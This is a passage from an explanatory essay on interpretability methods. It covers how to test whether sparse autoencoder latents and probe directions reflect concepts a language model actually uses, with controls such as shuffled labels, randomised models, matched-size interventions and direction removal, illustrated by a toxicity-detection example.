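The random labels must follow a pattern that recurs in the test data. If the toxicity team shuffled its labels, no classifier could beat guessing on new comments, and every method would look selective. The team could instead toss a coin for each discussion thread and give all its comments the same label. For AlignSAE, one could divide the 1,000 people at random into six groups, train the six reserved latents to identify the group, and test them on other questions about the same people. If binding again came close to 100%,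 the original result would be weak evidence about how GPT-2 organises relations. Yang and colleagues' main experiments include no such control.

Shuffling labels is useful when it preserves a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so position still predicts success. On average, probes trained on the real labels had an AUROC 0.284 higher than probes trained on the shuffled labels for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. The toxicity team could shuffle labels within each topic to see how much of its latent's score comes from topic.

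*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the representation cannot encode random labels. A word's random tag depends only on the word, so a representation that identifies words clearly may make the tags easy to read. A high score on the control task would then reflect the representation rather than the probe. The objection matters less for a reserved latent, because under either explanation, a clean latent for random groups is no evidence that the model uses those groups as a concept.

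### Random models and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models. The two sets of latents often received similar automated interpretability scores, especially in the larger models. But latents from the randomised models mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from the trained models fired on more varied tokens in later layers.

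The toxicity team could train the same reserved latent on a randomised copy of its model. That latent might also detect toxic comments well, because they contain many recognisable words. Only the difference between the two latents' scores would reflect something the model had learned.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. Their main comparison uses a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On RAVEL, the city-editing test, this version scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary SAE. But the decoder could still learn a good deal under this constraint. For example, a direction equal to 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times a perpendicular target meets the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target.

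With a completely frozen decoder, RAVEL scores were only 0.57 to 0.62, so learned directions did help with editing. Freezing the decoder made less difference to detection. In one comparison, the best single latent reached 0.70 with either a trained or a frozen decoder, probably because the encoder could still learn and there were tens of thousands of latents to choose from.

Trained dictionaries do better than random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and similar sparsity. On three biomedical matching tests, the SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct match appears nearer the top of a ranked list.

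### Interventions with matched directions

A latent could pass all the tests so far by matching a property that the later layers ignore. To find out whether those layers respond to the latent, the team has to change the activation and compare the effect with that of other changes of the same size. For example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe to find a direction for errors that spread through a model's reasoning, then steered along it at a range of strengths. In a first summary, the error rate seemed to rise from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. However, that summary pooled three types of example whose error rates were about 0%, 0% and 94% at any strength. When the types were separated, steering along the probe's direction had the same effect as steering along a random one.

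A random direction is a weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any particular direction. Stronger controls are the probe's direction, the difference in means and the decoder direction of a latent trained on control labels, all scaled to the same length. AlignSAE's two-step experiment included the probe's direction. The success measure also needs checking. In *WriteSAE* (2026), random changes of matched size scored above 0.99 on a selectivity measure, so a high score could not distinguish an SAE's direction from a random one.

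The team can also remove a direction and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this test can mislead. In Guo and colleagues' example, two numbers in the activation were always equal, and the later layers used only the second. Removing the first would leave the output unchanged even though the model depends on the information, and a new probe could still read it from the second. Jiang found the same pattern in small models that tracked brackets and other running states. When Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe was as accurate as the first had been.

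Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe could beat guessing, and deleted the subspace spanned by those directions while the model ran. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%. In one of these models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. For the toxicity team, this test could show that the model depends on linearly readable information about toxicity, but not that it uses the reserved latent's direction to get that information.

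### Why successful steering is not enough

A direction can detect a concept and control the output even if the unmodified model never uses it. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in earlier work on dormant pathways, which ordinary text does not activate but which would affect later layers if activated. Suppose an activation has three numbers, $(p,q,r)$, and the later layers produce an angry reply with probability $\sigma(-2+4q+4r)$. This probability does not depend on $p$, and $q$ is always zero on ordinary text. The team steers with $d=(1,1,0)$.

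| | Activation | Chance of an angry reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean comment | $(0,0,0)$ | 12% |
| Toxic comment | $(1,0,1)$ | 88% |
| Clean comment plus $d$ | $(1,1,0)$ | 88% |
| Toxic comment minus $d$ | $(0,-1,1)$ | 12% |

The dot product with $d$ separates the comments perfectly, and steering along $d$ works in both directions. But detection relies on $p$, which the later layers don't use, and steering relies on $q$, which doesn't vary without steering. When the model isn't steered, the anger in its output comes entirely from $r$.

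An SAE's reconstruction loss partly protects against this error. Because $q$ never varies, the best decoder direction for a latent that matches the labels is $(1,0,1)$, which includes $r$ and leaves out $q$. Methods that train a direction for its effect on the output, such as ReFT-r1, can include $q$. But an SAE's latent may still detect toxicity from $p$ alone. If a free latent also reconstructs $r$ in its place, the reserved latent's direction becomes $(1,0,0)$, and steering with it does nothing.

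Large steering vectors can also work differently from the model's own computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) located the subspace where a model tracks intermediate states. A steering vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of held-out cases, but it changed the activation more than twice as much as a direct edit of that subspace did, and most of the change was outside the subspace.

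Such detours may be uncommon. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines several standard interventions on unmodified models, including swaps along difference-in-means directions. At most 0.8% of the successful interventions relied on later-layer activity outside its normal range. None of them used SAE latents, however, and they may be gentler than steering at high strength. AlignSAE's two-step swaps, for example, worked best at a strength of about 50, compared with 2 in the simpler task.

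The toxicity team could run a similar check by recording the activity of the later layers on ordinary comments, setting the reserved latent only to values it takes on real toxic comments, and seeing whether the steered activity stays within the recorded range. In the small example, this would reveal the problem with $d$, because $q$ would no longer be zero.
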